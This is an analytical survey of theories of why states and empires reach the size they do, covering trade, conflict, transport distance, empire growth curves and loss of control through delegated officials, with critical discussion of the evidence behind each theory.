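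Payments based on preferences can also seem unfair, because the region that most wants to leave may be rich. The economist Weese found that Japan could have raised welfare by paying richer municipalities to merge with others, a policy that would be hard to defend in an election. Most countries instead redistribute from rich regions to poor ones, which can make secession more likely because a rich region keeps its tax base if it leaves. A poor region has to weigh the transfers it would lose against the chance to set its own policy.

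### Evidence on heterogeneity cost

Comparing the diversity of large and small countries is not a straightforward test of the theory. If diversity makes large states harder to sustain, people in diverse regions will have formed small states, and large countries may be no more diverse than small ones. Spolaore compares this to housing before central heating. People in cold climates built small houses because large ones were hard to heat, and their small houses may still have been colder than the large houses further south. The theory predicts only that a given country would become more diverse if it added another region.

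Borders drawn by outsiders offer better evidence. According to Spolaore, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou found that African ethnic groups split between colonies suffered longer and more devastating civil wars. Another study found that genetic, linguistic and cultural distances help explain the timing of secessions from Yugoslavia. These findings make it likely that heterogeneity costs are substantial. But the formula for the efficient size requires measuring those costs in the same units as the saving from a larger tax base, which neither study does.

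There is some evidence that nations and other jurisdictions can be too small. Hayashi, Nishikawa and Weese found that Japanese municipal services have large economies of scale and that there are more municipalities than would be efficient. Goyal and Staal (2004) identify a similar problem in votes on separation between two regions. People near the boundary lose more from a split than people further away, but the voting rule tends to under-represent them.

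### Freer trade and smaller states

A large country also gives its firms a large home market. This matters a great deal when tariffs and other barriers make it expensive to sell abroad, and much less when trade is free. In Alesina and colleagues' model, income per person rises with the size of the country, by an amount that shrinks as the world becomes more open. If b is the extra income per unit of size, the efficient size becomes

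√(4k/(ga − 4b)).

With k = 1 and ga = 64 as before, b is zero under completely free trade and the efficient number of nations is four. The efficient number falls to two if trade barriers raise b to 12, and to a single world state if they raise b to 15. The formulas for voters and rulers also give fewer nations as b rises. Better technology makes the home market more valuable wherever barriers remain, so technical progress without freer trade should produce larger countries.

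The city-states of Renaissance Italy and the Low Countries fit this account. They lived by trade and provided few public goods, so they lost little by being small. Later the large monarchies of Europe turned to protectionism and self-sufficiency, and the Italian city-states lost their leading position. New military technology also contributed to their decline by increasing the advantages of scale in war.

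Alesina and colleagues tested whether a country's size matters less for economic growth when its economy is open. Using averages for each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s in up to 113 countries, they related growth to population, openness (imports plus exports as a share of output) and the product of the two. The theory predicts that population and openness each raise growth, but that each matters less when the other is high. The estimates had the predicted signs and were statistically significant, with or without controls for a long list of other influences on growth.

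| Country | Why they chose it | Change | Effect on annual growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seychelles | Smallest in the sample | Openness rises by 42 points | +1.40 |
| Mali | Median population | Openness rises by 42 points | +0.42 |
| Argentina | Relatively closed (15%) | Population ten times larger | +0.78 |
| South Korea | Median openness (54%) | Population ten times larger | +0.33 |

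More openness had no estimated effect on growth for a country the size of France. A larger population had no estimated effect once trade reached about 82% of output.

Fast growth could cause a country to trade more, so Alesina and colleagues estimated openness from features such as being an island or having no coast, which should affect growth only through trade. The pattern remained, although in some of these estimates it was no longer significant at the 5% level. The results are good evidence that a large home market helps a closed economy more than an open one. They don't show that borders move in response, since growth could depend on size in this way even if borders never changed.

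Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2000), in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, tested whether the trade regime influences the creation of states and concluded that it does. Trade became freer after 1945 while the number of independent countries rose from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002, which supports their conclusion. But decolonisation and democratisation happened in the same period, and according to the theory itself, democratisation leads to secession.

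The nineteenth century is harder to explain. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, report that the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 between 1830 and 1914, during the first great expansion of world trade, but rose above 190 during the second, which began around 1950. One way to reconcile the two periods is to treat empires and trade agreements as alternative ways of lowering the cost of trade across borders. Bonfatti and Coşar's model already treats empires this way. Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, a survey of the field, lists unions that integrate their members' commerce among the developments that can lead to secession. Within such a union, Catalans or Scots can hope to leave a large state without losing access to a large market. Freer trade favours small states only if they can expect to keep their access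 to foreign markets after independence.

Small countries also have more reason to keep trade free, because they depend on it. The world could therefore settle into a stable pattern of either a few large, relatively closed states or many small, open ones.

### Settling trade and borders together

The models so far take the degree of openness as given and let borders adjust to it. But moving a border also changes which goods have to cross one. Li and Zhang (2026) solve for trade and borders together in *A Linear Model of Geopolitics*.

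The model represents the world as a line from −1 to 1. Every place on it has the same land and labour and makes its own product, and everyone wants some of every product. Goods move free of charge within a state, but beyond its border the cost of trade rises with distance at a rate τ. The lord of each place decides which state to belong to. A larger state gives him cheaper goods but also a burden of governing equal to hS, where S is the state's size and h is a constant.

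To the right of the central state, each state grows outward until

τ × R^(γ−1) × D = h.

The left side is the gain in consumption from adding one more unit of territory. D is the distance from the state's outer border to the end of the line, R measures how remote the state is from foreign goods, and γ, which is above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The right side is the cost of governing that extra unit, so the condition again sets marginal gain equal to marginal cost.

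Cheaper trade makes states smaller, as in the earlier models. With γ = 2 and h = 1, a state whose inner border is fixed at 0.2 extends to about 0.56 when the cost of trade, τ, is 1, but only to about 0.39 when τ is 0.8. This 20% fall in τ cuts the state's size almost in half. Borders can stay where they are only if h also falls, meaning that people become more willing to share a state.

Location also affects a state's size, unlike in Alesina and Spolaore's model, where all nations are equally large. Places near the centre of the line are close to most foreign goods, so they need a large home market less. When trade is costly enough, states further out are therefore larger. The central state is an exception. It can also be large because it can expand in both directions, and Li and Zhang compare it to the historical empires that arose near the centres of continents.

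They disagree with Alesina and Spolaore about democracy because the two models place the burden of a state's size on different people. In their model, only the lords bear it. Workers benefit from cheaper goods, so giving them a say in where borders go produces larger states, or fewer of them. Alesina and Spolaore assume that the burden falls on every citizen who lives far from the government. This seems closer to modern secession movements, in which ordinary voters care a great deal about language and self-government.

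### Objections

Several of the best-known results depend on convenient assumptions. In his review for the Independent Institute, Friedman argues that this is true of the result that voters tend to create too many countries. If the loss from a distant government rises faster than distance, so that a small minority at the edges suffers very badly, that minority would gain enormously from independence but could be too small to win a vote. Majority rule would then keep the country too large. He says the model shows only that there is no good reason to expect majority voting to produce the right size.

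Radax reached a similar conclusion by changing the assumption about where people live. The original model spreads them evenly along the line, which makes all nations the same size, whereas the real world has a few very populous countries and many tiny ones. He computed the outcomes for several uneven distributions and found four patterns, with the behaviour of the original model as the exception. He also points out that when location and preference are the same thing, the model can't include an isolated minority, such as a Hungarian town surrounded by Romanian villages.

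Friedman also doubts the evidence for economies of scale. Government spending takes a smaller share of output in larger countries, but the saving is not statistically significant for defence, where one would most expect it. It is significant for schools, which is surprising because even a small country has many of them. He thinks the test is wrong in any case. If public goods are cheaper per person in a large country, its citizens may buy more of them, just as people buy more beef when the price falls, so total spending could go up or down.

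A more basic difficulty is that war has played a large part in drawing real borders. Few countries have voted on their borders, and Bismarck said that "iron and blood" had settled Germany's. Economists have responded by adding conflict to the models. In Spolaore's example of the three regions, the North and South can fight the Centre for independence, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total weapons. With a heterogeneity cost of 75 and a fixed cost of government, including defence, of 90, the rebels win one time in three. If a foreign threat recedes and the fixed cost drops to 75, their chance rises to one half. Differing preferences and economies of scale still matter, because they determine how much each side is willing to spend on the fight.

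Peace may therefore lead to smaller states, but these do not necessarily make the world more peaceful. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, find that a lower risk of war leads to more countries and possibly to more local conflicts. Four nations form six pairs that could go to war, and five form ten. If every pair is equally likely to fight, the risk for each pair would have to fall by more than 40% for five nations to have fewer wars than four.

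The map alone is unlikely to show which theory is right. *The Topography of Nations* (Allen, 2023) derives conditions for stable borders from the efficient transport of resources and finds that the borders they predict are close to Europe's actual ones. But the same conditions follow from quite different assumptions about politics, so a good fit doesn't show whether voters or rulers determine borders.

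None of these theories explains why governing becomes more expensive as a state grows. In Li and Zhang's model, h stands for the domestic conflicts and coordination work that come with size, but the model assumes its value. Without an independent measure of h, the model is open to the same circular reasoning as Gilpin's. Alesina and Spolaore do better, because they derive their heterogeneity cost from how preferences vary along the line, but they leave out the officials who run the country. Alesina and colleagues argue that administrative costs limit only very large countries and so can't explain most existing borders, since the median country has fewer than six million people. Friedman replies that even a small nation is as big as a large firm and has the same administrative problems. On either view, a model of very large states such as Rome or the Ottoman Empire should include the cost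 of administration.

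## Distance, travel time and the recorded sizes of empires

The rulers of Rome and the Ottoman Empire had to move orders, troops and supplies over thousands of kilometres. Findlay's model includes this difficulty only as one reason why each extra soldier extends the empire's radius by less than the last. The economist Kenneth Boulding made distance the main variable in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). His principle, as quoted in *Proximity, maps and conflict* (Pickering 2012), was "the further, the weaker". The loss-of-strength gradient is the rate at which usable military power falls with distance from home. According to *Geography and Technology of Conflict* (Anderton and Carter 2012), Boulding adapted the model from economic theories of spatial competition, in which firms at different locations compete for territory.

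Suppose country A has a strength of 100 at its capital, and country B has a strength of 80 at its own capital 1,000 km away. Each loses 10 for every 100 km its forces travel. At x km from A's capital, A's strength is 100 − 0.1x and B's is 80 − 0.1(1,000 − x). Both equal 40 at 600 km. A is stronger up to that point and B beyond it, so the frontier settles there.

| A's loss per 100 km | B's loss per 100 km | Frontier's distance from A's capital |
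|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 600 km |
| 5 | 5 | 700 km |
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 km |
| 5 | 10 | 800 km |
| 10 | 5 | 467 km |

When transport improves for both sides, the frontier moves toward the weaker one, which distance had been protecting. Once each side's strength falls by only 2 per 100 km, the frontier reaches B's capital. With any further improvement, A is stronger everywhere, and B survives only as long as A chooses not to attack. If only one side has the better transport, the frontier moves toward the other side, even if the side with better transport is the weaker one.

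The frontier in this example is the furthest that A can advance, which may be beyond its equilibrium size.

The model is hard to test because strength and distance are both hard to measure. In 1962 Boulding thought that researchers could construct a measure of strength, but by 1989 he considered it "virtually impossible". The distance between two countries depends on how it is measured. Washington and Mexico City are about 3,000 km apart, but the United States and Mexico share a border. Pickering offers ten measures and advises researchers to use the one that fits their hypothesis. This is sensible, but an analyst who chooses the measure after seeing where a border lies can make the gradient fit almost any map.

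A laboratory experiment can avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the costs. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends Boulding's model and tests it in a territorial experiment that varied the fixed cost of entering a conflict. Players were more likely to hold separate territories when fixed costs were higher, as the model predicted.

By 1965 Boulding was writing about the much greater range of modern weapons, which reduces the protection that distance gives. A later reply, which Military Wiki summarises, held that easier transport may be temporary and that air power has not permanently replaced ground forces stationed near the fighting. The two positions partly concern different tasks. A missile can destroy a distant city, but collecting taxes from it requires people or machines there.

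### Simulated maps

Boulding's example fixes each country's home strength, although conquest usually adds to it. Komlos and Artzrouni (1996), in *The Formation of the European State System*, let states grow by conquest and assumed that wars are harder to win further from the centre of power. Their model reproduced the basic features of the European state system. In their formula, a state's military power is

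P = A / (δ + exp(γF + β)),

where A is its area, F is the length of its border, and δ, β and γ are positive constants. More land increases power, while a longer border reduces it at a rate that depends on γ.

If δ and β are left out, γ is 0.05 and all countries are square, a country 10 units across has a power of 13.5. A country 20 units across has four times as much land, but its power is only 7.3. Power is greatest where the strength gained from a little more land equals the strength lost by defending a longer border, which resembles the marginal rule. However, a state in the simulation keeps fighting past that point instead of choosing to stop, and it begins to lose more often.

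Kuperman (2018), in *A model for the emergence of geopolitical division*, added capitals. He replaced the length of the border with a sum that depends on the distance from each border point to the capital, and he gave coasts less weight because they are easier to defend. His map is a grid of 60 by 60 squares, which 400 equal states share at the start. When two neighbours fight, the stronger wins with probability

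1 − 0.5 × exp(−k(P₁/P₂ − 1)),

where P₁ is the greater power, P₂ is the lesser, and k sets how much power matters. If k is 1, a state with twice its opponent's power wins about 82% of the time.

When Kuperman let chance alone decide the fights, one state eventually took the whole map. When power decided them, several states survived and kept fighting, but the map changed little. In the version based on border length, the number of survivors is proportional to γ². If better transport or communication halves γ, a quarter as many states survive, each about four times as large. The effect is weaker in one version with capitals, where halving γ removes about 37% of the states. The simulated capitals tend to end up near the middle of their countries, as many real capitals in Eurasia do.

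These simulations show that distance can stop a single state from taking all the territory, even if its neighbours never form an alliance. But the formula makes power fall exponentially as the border lengthens, so some limit is almost certain. Kuperman doesn't estimate γ from historical evidence, and his states can't break up from within. He also leaves out changes in military technology and differences in population density.

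### Five thousand years of borders

The political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the areas of empires through history. In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), he defined an empire as any relatively large sovereign state whose parts were not themselves sovereign. He got most of his figures by measuring territories on the maps in historical atlases. His *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) extends the record to 1995.

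| State | Date | Area (million km²) | Share of the world's land, without Antarctica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Egypt | about 3000 BC | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| Achaemenid Persia | 500 BC | 5.5 | 4% |
| Islamic Caliphate | AD 720 | 11.1 | 8% |
| Mongol Empire | 1309 | 24 | 18% |
| British Empire | 1920 | 35.5 | 27% |

Taagepera found sudden increases in the area of the largest states around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. In the first, the formation of Egypt's two kingdoms raised the maximum area about tenfold, and their unification raised it further. The increase around 600 BC is the clearest, because the largest state never exceeded 1.1 million km² before 650 BC and never fell below 2.3 million after the change. Taagepera is less certain about the increase around 1600, because the record areas rose no more sharply than they had between the Caliphate and the Mongols. His evidence for it is that large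 states have remained common since then, even after the colonial empires broke up.

Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *More People and Yet Fewer States*, name the three phases after runners, riders and engineers, and attribute them to breakthroughs in message speed. Persia's relay stations fit this explanation. Taagepera's main examples for the last phase are the compass and the telegraph, but the London Review of Books points out that the telegraph came too late to explain an increase in 1600. Taagepera and Nemčok develop the idea in a later book, *More People, Fewer States*, which reduces the problem by starting the engineers' phase in 1800.

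Other things changed at the same time as message speed. Taagepera also credits the Persians and Chinese with better ways of giving power to distant governors without letting them become independent. He sees no fundamental difference in technology or political organisation between the Mongols and the Persians, whose empire was less than a quarter as large. If he is right, message speed can set only a loose upper limit on an empire's size, and other causes determine how close a state comes to it.

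Area is also a poor guide to what an empire gained. To measure how concentrated the world's land or population was, Taagepera calculated an "effective number" of states, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. Two equal states give an effective number of 2, while a state with 90% of the land and another with 10% give 1.2. The effective number by area fell from perhaps a million before 3000 BC to 24 in 1995, but by population it was already about 5 around AD 100 and was about 5 again after 1800.

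The largest modern empires held much more land than the ancient ones, but the world's population was no more concentrated in a few states than in ancient times. Much of the added land was desert, steppe or tundra, which brought in little revenue and often needed few troops. Under the marginal rule, a million square kilometres of Canadian tundra may add less to an empire's costs and gains than one crowded river valley.

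The measurements also contain errors. In *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), a post on the blog Book and Sword, the historian Sean Manning traces some of them to atlases from the 1960s and 1970s. A later list based on Taagepera's work includes a Median empire of 2.8 million km² in 585 BC, which most specialists now doubt existed. Manning estimates Achaemenid Persia at 6.9 million km² by adding up the modern countries it covered, a quarter more than Taagepera's figure. The difference may depend on who counts as the ruler of empty desert. Without the Medes, the increase around 600 BC would still appear, but some decades later, with the Persian conquests.

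### Two weeks from the capital

Marchetti and Ausubel, in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, used Taagepera's data to study how twenty empires grew. They found that most followed a logistic curve, an S-shaped path that rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at a maximum, and that a few followed a combination of such curves. Growth from 10% to 90% of the maximum took between 10 years, for the Seljuk Turks, and 350 years, for the Portuguese.

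A logistic curve fits many things that grow and then stop. Marchetti and Ausubel estimate each empire's maximum size from the record of its growth, so a good fit describes the expansion without explaining why it ended. Their most interesting case is Russia. The curve fitted to its expansion under the tsars gives a maximum of 17.5 million km². The empire later exceeded this by several million km², but after 1991 Russia was left with 17.1 million. This looks like a return to an equilibrium size, but it could be a coincidence, since the Soviet Union broke up along the borders of its republics.

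To explain the maximum, they argue that empires stop growing when the frontier is about 14 days from the capital by the fastest transport available. At the Inca empire's greatest extent, relay runners covering 250 km a day could take a message from Cuzco to the furthest frontier in 14 days. Persian couriers could reach the most remote provinces in 15 days.

The proposed reason is that subjects must renew their submission to the ruler every lunar month, and travelling 14 days each way takes 28 days. Marchetti and Ausubel call this "a daring anthropological leap" and offer no direct evidence for it. It also doesn't fit how they measure travel. If submission requires a visit, the ruler or an official has to make the journey, and neither could have travelled day and night like a relay of runners. Troops sent to put down a revolt, marching 25 km a day, would cover only 350 km in two weeks, a tenth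 of the distance an Inca message could travel.

Marchetti and Ausubel give travel times for only some of the twenty empires, and some of those times count against the rule. Persian couriers reached Sardis, near the western edge of the empire, in a week. Marchetti and Ausubel describe the Mongol empire both as too large to cross in 14 days and as having a post that could reach any place in a couple of weeks. Aztec messengers ran as fast as the Incas', but the Aztec empire was about a seventh as large, so something other than travel time must have stopped its growth.

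The choice of cases is another weakness. Marchetti and Ausubel chose the twenty empires, which they call extreme examples, from about 80 in Taagepera's data. A state whose neighbours stopped its expansion three days' travel from its capital would probably not be on the list. Even so, by Marchetti and Ausubel's own account, six of the seven largest empires on it (Britain, the Mongols, Russia, Spain, Portugal and France) exceeded the limit. Their explanation is that these empires relied on viceroys or other local rulers, or soon split up. If so, an empire could grow well beyond two weeks' travel by delegating enough, at the risk of disloyal officials.

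There is better support for the more modest claim that transport costs influence where borders lie. In *Empire Shapes, Languages, and Reigns* (2024), Taagepera and Nemčok find that Rome's borders largely follow a simple rule, with the empire extending up to 400 km inland and up to 2,200 km from Rome. Travel by sea was much cheaper than travel by land, so Boulding's gradient also predicts an empire that stretched along the coasts. However, they fitted both distances to an existing map, so the rule needs to be tested on other empires built around a sea.

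The telegraph cut the delay in sending orders from weeks to minutes, although even minutes could matter to an AI that thinks much faster than people. Britain completed a telegraph network around its empire in 1902 and began to lose the empire within half a century. Marchetti and Ausubel say the network came too late. Alternatively, slow messages may no longer have limited the empire's size.

### An equation for rise and fall

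A logistic curve levels off but never falls, so it can't describe decline. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies can decline because added complexity brings diminishing returns, until the cost of maintaining their organisation exceeds the benefits. For example, the first tax office in a province might raise many times what it costs to run, while the tenth barely covers its salaries.

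Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, try to express this idea in a single equation:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − e^(αt)).

Here x is the empire's area as a share of its maximum, and t is the number of years since its peak (negative before the peak). The term e^(αt) represents the burden of administration and coordination, which they call the "chronophage", or time-eater. Long before the peak, the burden is close to zero and the empire grows at the rate r. At the peak, the burden equals 1 and growth stops. After the peak, the burden keeps increasing at the rate α and the empire shrinks.

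The solution is

x = x_max · exp(s + sαt − s·e^(αt)), where s = r/α.

The curve generalises Benjamin Gompertz's 1825 formula for how the risk of death increases with age. For the British Empire, the growth rate without the burden (r) is 1.3% a year, and the peak is in 1923. The burden grows at 7.05% a year (α), so it doubles about every ten years. The curve puts the empire at about a third of its maximum area in 1823, 38% in 1953 and less than 1% in 1973.

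Roman and colleagues fit the equation to fourteen empires:

- **Maritime:** British, French, Spanish and Portuguese.
- **Land:** Mongol, Qing, Mughal and Seljuk, the Islamic Caliphate and the Delhi Sultanate.
- **Wartime:** Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan, Napoleonic France and the Italian Empire.

The typical error is between 3% and 11% of an empire's maximum area, which is small for a curve whose shape depends on only three numbers.

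They also look for evidence of the burden itself. Britain's Colonial Service had about 1,000 overseas officers around 1900, 8,000 in 1938, 11,000 in 1947 and nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. They put this growth at 5 to 7% a year, close to the fitted 7.05%. Qing spending rose by about 2% a year, compared with a fitted 1.55%.

### What the fit can show

The British match is weaker than it looks, because the number of officers grew by an average of only 5.4% a year from 1900 to 1954. At 7.05% a year, it would have reached about 45,000 instead of 18,000. Growth reached 7% a year only after 1947, when India had left the empire. The number of officers therefore grew fastest while the empire was shrinking, which is hard to explain if the empire's size determined the burden.

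For Nazi Germany, Roman and colleagues use the square root of national output, which grew by about 3% a year, close to the fitted 2.7%. They argue that output depends on interactions within the economy and so rises with the square of the economy's effective size. Output itself grew by about 6% a year, which would not have matched. Output is also a strange measure of burden, since a larger economy can support a larger army.

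The fitted values of α vary enormously.

| Empire | Fitted peak | α per year | Time for the burden to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic Caliphate | 747 | 0.0005 | 1,300 years |
| Mongol Empire | 1292 | 0.004 | 160 years |
| Qing China | 1824 | 0.016 | 45 years |
| British Empire | 1923 | 0.07 | 10 years |
| Napoleonic France | 1811 | 0.7 | 1 year |
| Imperial Japan | 1944 | 8 | 1 month |

Over the 323 years of data for the Caliphate, the burden grows by only 19%, and the curve is almost a symmetrical bell. Japan's curve rises steadily and then falls almost vertically. A formula that can take both shapes will fit most histories with a single peak, whatever caused the decline. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas can produce similar shapes, but prefer theirs because it has few parameters, each with a clear meaning.

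Their treatment of the data also makes a single smooth peak more likely. They draw a smooth line through each series and fit the equation to 20 evenly spaced points on it. They remove some abrupt changes that they think probably result from how historians recorded the data, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822. But Brazil declared independence in 1822, so at least that loss was largely real.

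For China, they follow Taagepera's figures up to 1920 and then add the area that the Republic of China governed from Taiwan in 1949 and 1979. China therefore appears to decline permanently in their data, whereas Taagepera's own series continues with the People's Republic and recovers from the collapse to 9.7 million km² by 1950.

They exclude eight other empires, including Rome, the Ottomans, Byzantium and Ming China, because these didn't go through a single, internally driven cycle of growth and decline. They exclude Rome because its taxation, roads and permanent forces expanded with its territory, and it stayed large for a long time before it declined. Rome's history suggests that a government can keep up with the burden of size for centuries, so leaving it out removes one of the most important tests of the theory. They exclude Safavid Persia partly because it had powerful rivals and was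 conquered from outside, yet they include Nazi Germany and Napoleonic France, which coalitions of rivals defeated.

The most serious problem is that the equation makes the burden depend on time, not territory. If an empire gave up half its provinces, its burden would keep growing at the same rate, and a state that had never expanded would face the same growth. Even a perfect fit would therefore not show that size causes decline. Roman and colleagues derive the equation from a fuller model in which territory outgrows the state's capacity to support it, but to do so they drop the terms for the future value of extra capacity and for the tendency of territory and capacity to return to balance. These terms represent two ways a real government might cope with growth.

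Evidence on how long empires last also gives little support to the idea that their burden grows with age or size. Marchetti and Ausubel report that Samuel Arbesman found that the lifetimes of 41 empires follow an exponential distribution. In such a distribution, an empire that has lasted 200 years is no more likely to fall in the next year than one that has lasted 20. The burden could still grow with age if it grew at very different rates in different empires, because the fragile ones would fall early and leave the more durable ones.

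Taagepera found that large states typically spent 130 years above half their maximum size, with no trend over five thousand years. He also found that how long they lasted did not seem to depend on their size. Since he studied only large states, this doesn't rule out an effect of size, but if overexpansion were the usual cause of decline, one might expect the largest to have fallen sooner.

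## Governors, officials and the loss of control through delegation

A ruler whose provinces lie weeks from the capital has to let someone else govern them. This creates a principal-agent problem, in which the ruler (the principal) has difficulty controlling the governors (the agents) because they may have other aims or better information. Governors who steal revenue reduce the income from a province, and employing inspectors to watch them adds to the cost of running it.

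The political scientist Nicholas Anderson, in *Inadvertent Expansion*, points out that rulers lose control through delegation only when their governors both have different aims and know things the rulers don't. A ruler could trust a better-informed governor who shared his aims, and could restrain a dishonest one under constant watch. Slow communication made such supervision difficult. In 1850 officials in Saint Petersburg waited at least five months for a reply from the Amur basin in the Far East, and in 1852 officials in London waited about four months to hear from Burma.

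The aims of governors and their home governments can differ even when everyone is honest. In 1843 Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, defended the conquest of Sind to Queen Victoria. He wrote that a balance of power kept the peace in Europe, but that in India the British had to stay supreme or everyone would combine against them. To London, Sind was one distant frontier among many. Any successor would have faced the same local threats as Ellenborough, so replacing him might not have changed the policy.

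### Williamson's model of hierarchy

The American economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled how much of a leader's intent survives as it passes down a hierarchy. He was writing about firms, but ministers, governors and district officers form the same kind of hierarchy.

Each superior directs s subordinates, a number known as the span of control, and each subordinate carries out a fraction a of what the superior intended. At m steps below the ruler there are s^m officials, each of whom carries out a^m of what the ruler wanted. The missing share, 1 − a^m, is the control loss. After five steps, 59% of the ruler's intent remains if each subordinate carries out 90% of what the superior intended, compared with 95% if each carries out 99%.

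To see how this limits size, suppose each superior supervises 10 subordinates, and a local official who did exactly what the ruler wanted would collect 2 in tax. Local officials each earn 1, and pay doubles with each layer above them, up to and including the ruler.

| Steps | Local officials | Intent kept at 90% a step | Surplus | Intent kept at 99% a step | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 6 | 99% | 8 |
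| 2 | 100 | 81% | 38 | 98% | 72 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 210 | 97% | 693 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | **626** | 96% | 6,716 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | −6,894 | 95% | 65,206 |

At 90% a step, the state does best with four steps, and a fifth would bankrupt it. Each local official collects less as the chain grows, and after five steps he brings in only 1.18, too little to cover the wage bill. The higher salaries of senior officials are not the cause, because there are so few of these officials that the whole wage bill never exceeds 1.25 per local official.

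Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of this literature, gives Williamson's general solution for the best number of layers, counting the ruler as one:

n = 1 + [log(w/P) + log(s/(s − β)) + log(log s / log(as))] / log a.

Here w is the lowest wage, P is what an official would collect with no control loss, and β is the ratio of pay between one layer and the next. The numbers above give n = 5.0, which is the ruler plus four layers below.

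As a approaches 1, log a approaches zero and the best number of layers grows without limit, provided that officials bring in more than they cost. With no loss, every local official would collect 2 and cost at most 1.25, so each new layer would multiply the surplus about tenfold. A small loss may barely limit the size of the hierarchy. When a is 95%, the best hierarchy has nine steps and a billion local officials. When a is 99%, it has 46 steps and more officials than the number of people who have ever lived.

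The best size is therefore extremely sensitive to a. Raising a from 90% to 95% makes the best hierarchy 100,000 times larger, so it would matter a great deal if AI agents passed on orders more faithfully than people do. The model also can't predict the size of a real empire without a very precise measurement of a.

A state with perfect officials would still stop growing because of poorer and more distant provinces, rivals, rebels, and subjects who want a different government. Williamson's model leaves out these limits. In the imaginary example with five provinces, the state did best to stop at three even though it lost no control through delegation.

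A wider span would reduce the number of steps. A state with 10,000 local officials needs four steps if each superior has 10 subordinates and two if each has 100, but someone with 100 subordinates will supervise each of them badly. When Williamson let *a* fall as the span increased, he found that larger firms have more layers and narrower spans. Mookherjee warns that this result seems to depend on Williamson's choice of formula.

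### Why intent gets lost

Williamson's model assumes the control loss. To justify this assumption, he cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote his account of a drawing of an owl that became a recognisable cat after eighteen people copied it in turn. Williamson thought such losses would occur even if every subordinate shared the leader's aims, and would be worse if they didn't.

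But a government can avoid some of this copying. A printed decree reaches the lowest clerk in the ruler's own words, and an inspector can visit a village without asking the governor about it. Monitoring can also undo errors if someone can compare the copy with the original. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this idea because no copy can be more faithful than its original, but their argument holds only for a single chain. Their point that people misread even formal texts is stronger. From their simulation, they conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. Since "eventually" could mean centuries, this does little to explain where an empire stops expanding.

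Economists have had trouble deriving a limit on an organisation's size from laziness and dishonesty. In a 1978 model by Calvo and Wellisz, which Mookherjee describes, people work only if someone might catch them shirking. If they know exactly when the supervisor is watching, each hour of work takes an hour of supervision. The supervisors need watching too, so the hours in the owner's day limit the size of the whole organisation.

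Random checks let one supervisor keep several people working, and someone else can check several supervisors in the same way. An arrangement that is profitable enough with one layer can be repeated for any number of layers, so the organisation has no maximum size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that a 1981 paper refuted this result mathematically. But Mookherjee reports that later models with more realistic supervision also have no limit on size under plausible conditions.

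Bribery makes supervision more expensive. Suppose a province can pay 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, and only the governor knows which it is. A ruler who always asks for 60 lets the governor keep 40 in good years. An honest inspector could recover that money, but the governor would pay up to 40 to keep an inspector silent, so the ruler must offer inspectors at least 40 for evidence of a good year.

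The ruler could get this reward back by selling the inspector's post for its average value, 20 a year. But a cautious buyer might pay only 12, because half the years would bring him nothing. The ruler would then receive 72 a year on average instead of 80. This is a simplified version of a 1986 model by the economist Jean Tirole, in which collusion costs the principal nothing if the supervisor doesn't mind risk, and the cost rises the more he dislikes it. It is unclear whether such costs limit size. Mookherjee cites one model in which collusion limits size, and another in which supervisors cross-check their neighbours and it doesn't.

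### Conquests that the capital did not order

In the cases so far, delegation has only made a state smaller than it would otherwise be. If the third imaginary province yields 60 and officials lose or steal a fifth of that, the state receives 48 but spends 50, so it should stop at two provinces. But an official who controls troops can also make the state larger.

Anderson calls expansion inadvertent when people on the periphery plan and carry it out without authorisation from the capital. *Inadvertent Expansion* lists 258 successful conquests and coerced annexations by great powers between 1816 and 2014. Of the 251 that Anderson could classify, 55 (22%) were inadvertent.

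| Power | Inadvertent cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 20 | Singapore (1819), Sind (1843), Zulu Kingdom (1879) |
| France | 19 | Tahiti (1842), Tonkin (1883), Chad (1900) |
| Russia | 7 | Amur region (1850), Tashkent (1865) |
| Germany | 4 | South-West Africa (1884) |
| Japan | 4 | Manchuria (1932) |
| United States | 1 | Florida (1818) |

The people who expanded empires without their governments' authorisation included officers, colonial officials, explorers and merchants. Germany's first overseas colony, South-West Africa, began when the trader Adolph Lüderitz annexed land without authorisation.

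A ruler who would never have ordered a conquest may still have good reason to keep it. The fourth imaginary province would bring in 45 a year and cost 65, so a ruler deciding in advance would leave it alone. Suppose 25 of the 65 is the cost of the conquest itself, spread over the years. Once a governor has conquered the province, the state can't recover that 25. Holding the province costs only the other 40, which is less than the 45 it brings in, so the ruler does better to keep it, although the state is 20 a year worse off than if the governor had not conquered it.

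Anderson adds two political reasons. Elites and the public tend to rally behind their countrymen abroad, and some agents exploited this. Cecil Rhodes recruited young men from influential families for his expedition to what became Rhodesia, so that London would be under pressure to rescue them if necessary. Leaders also feared that withdrawal would damage their prestige. When Tsar Nicholas I heard that an explorer had annexed the Amur basin, he declared that the Russian flag, once raised, must never come down.

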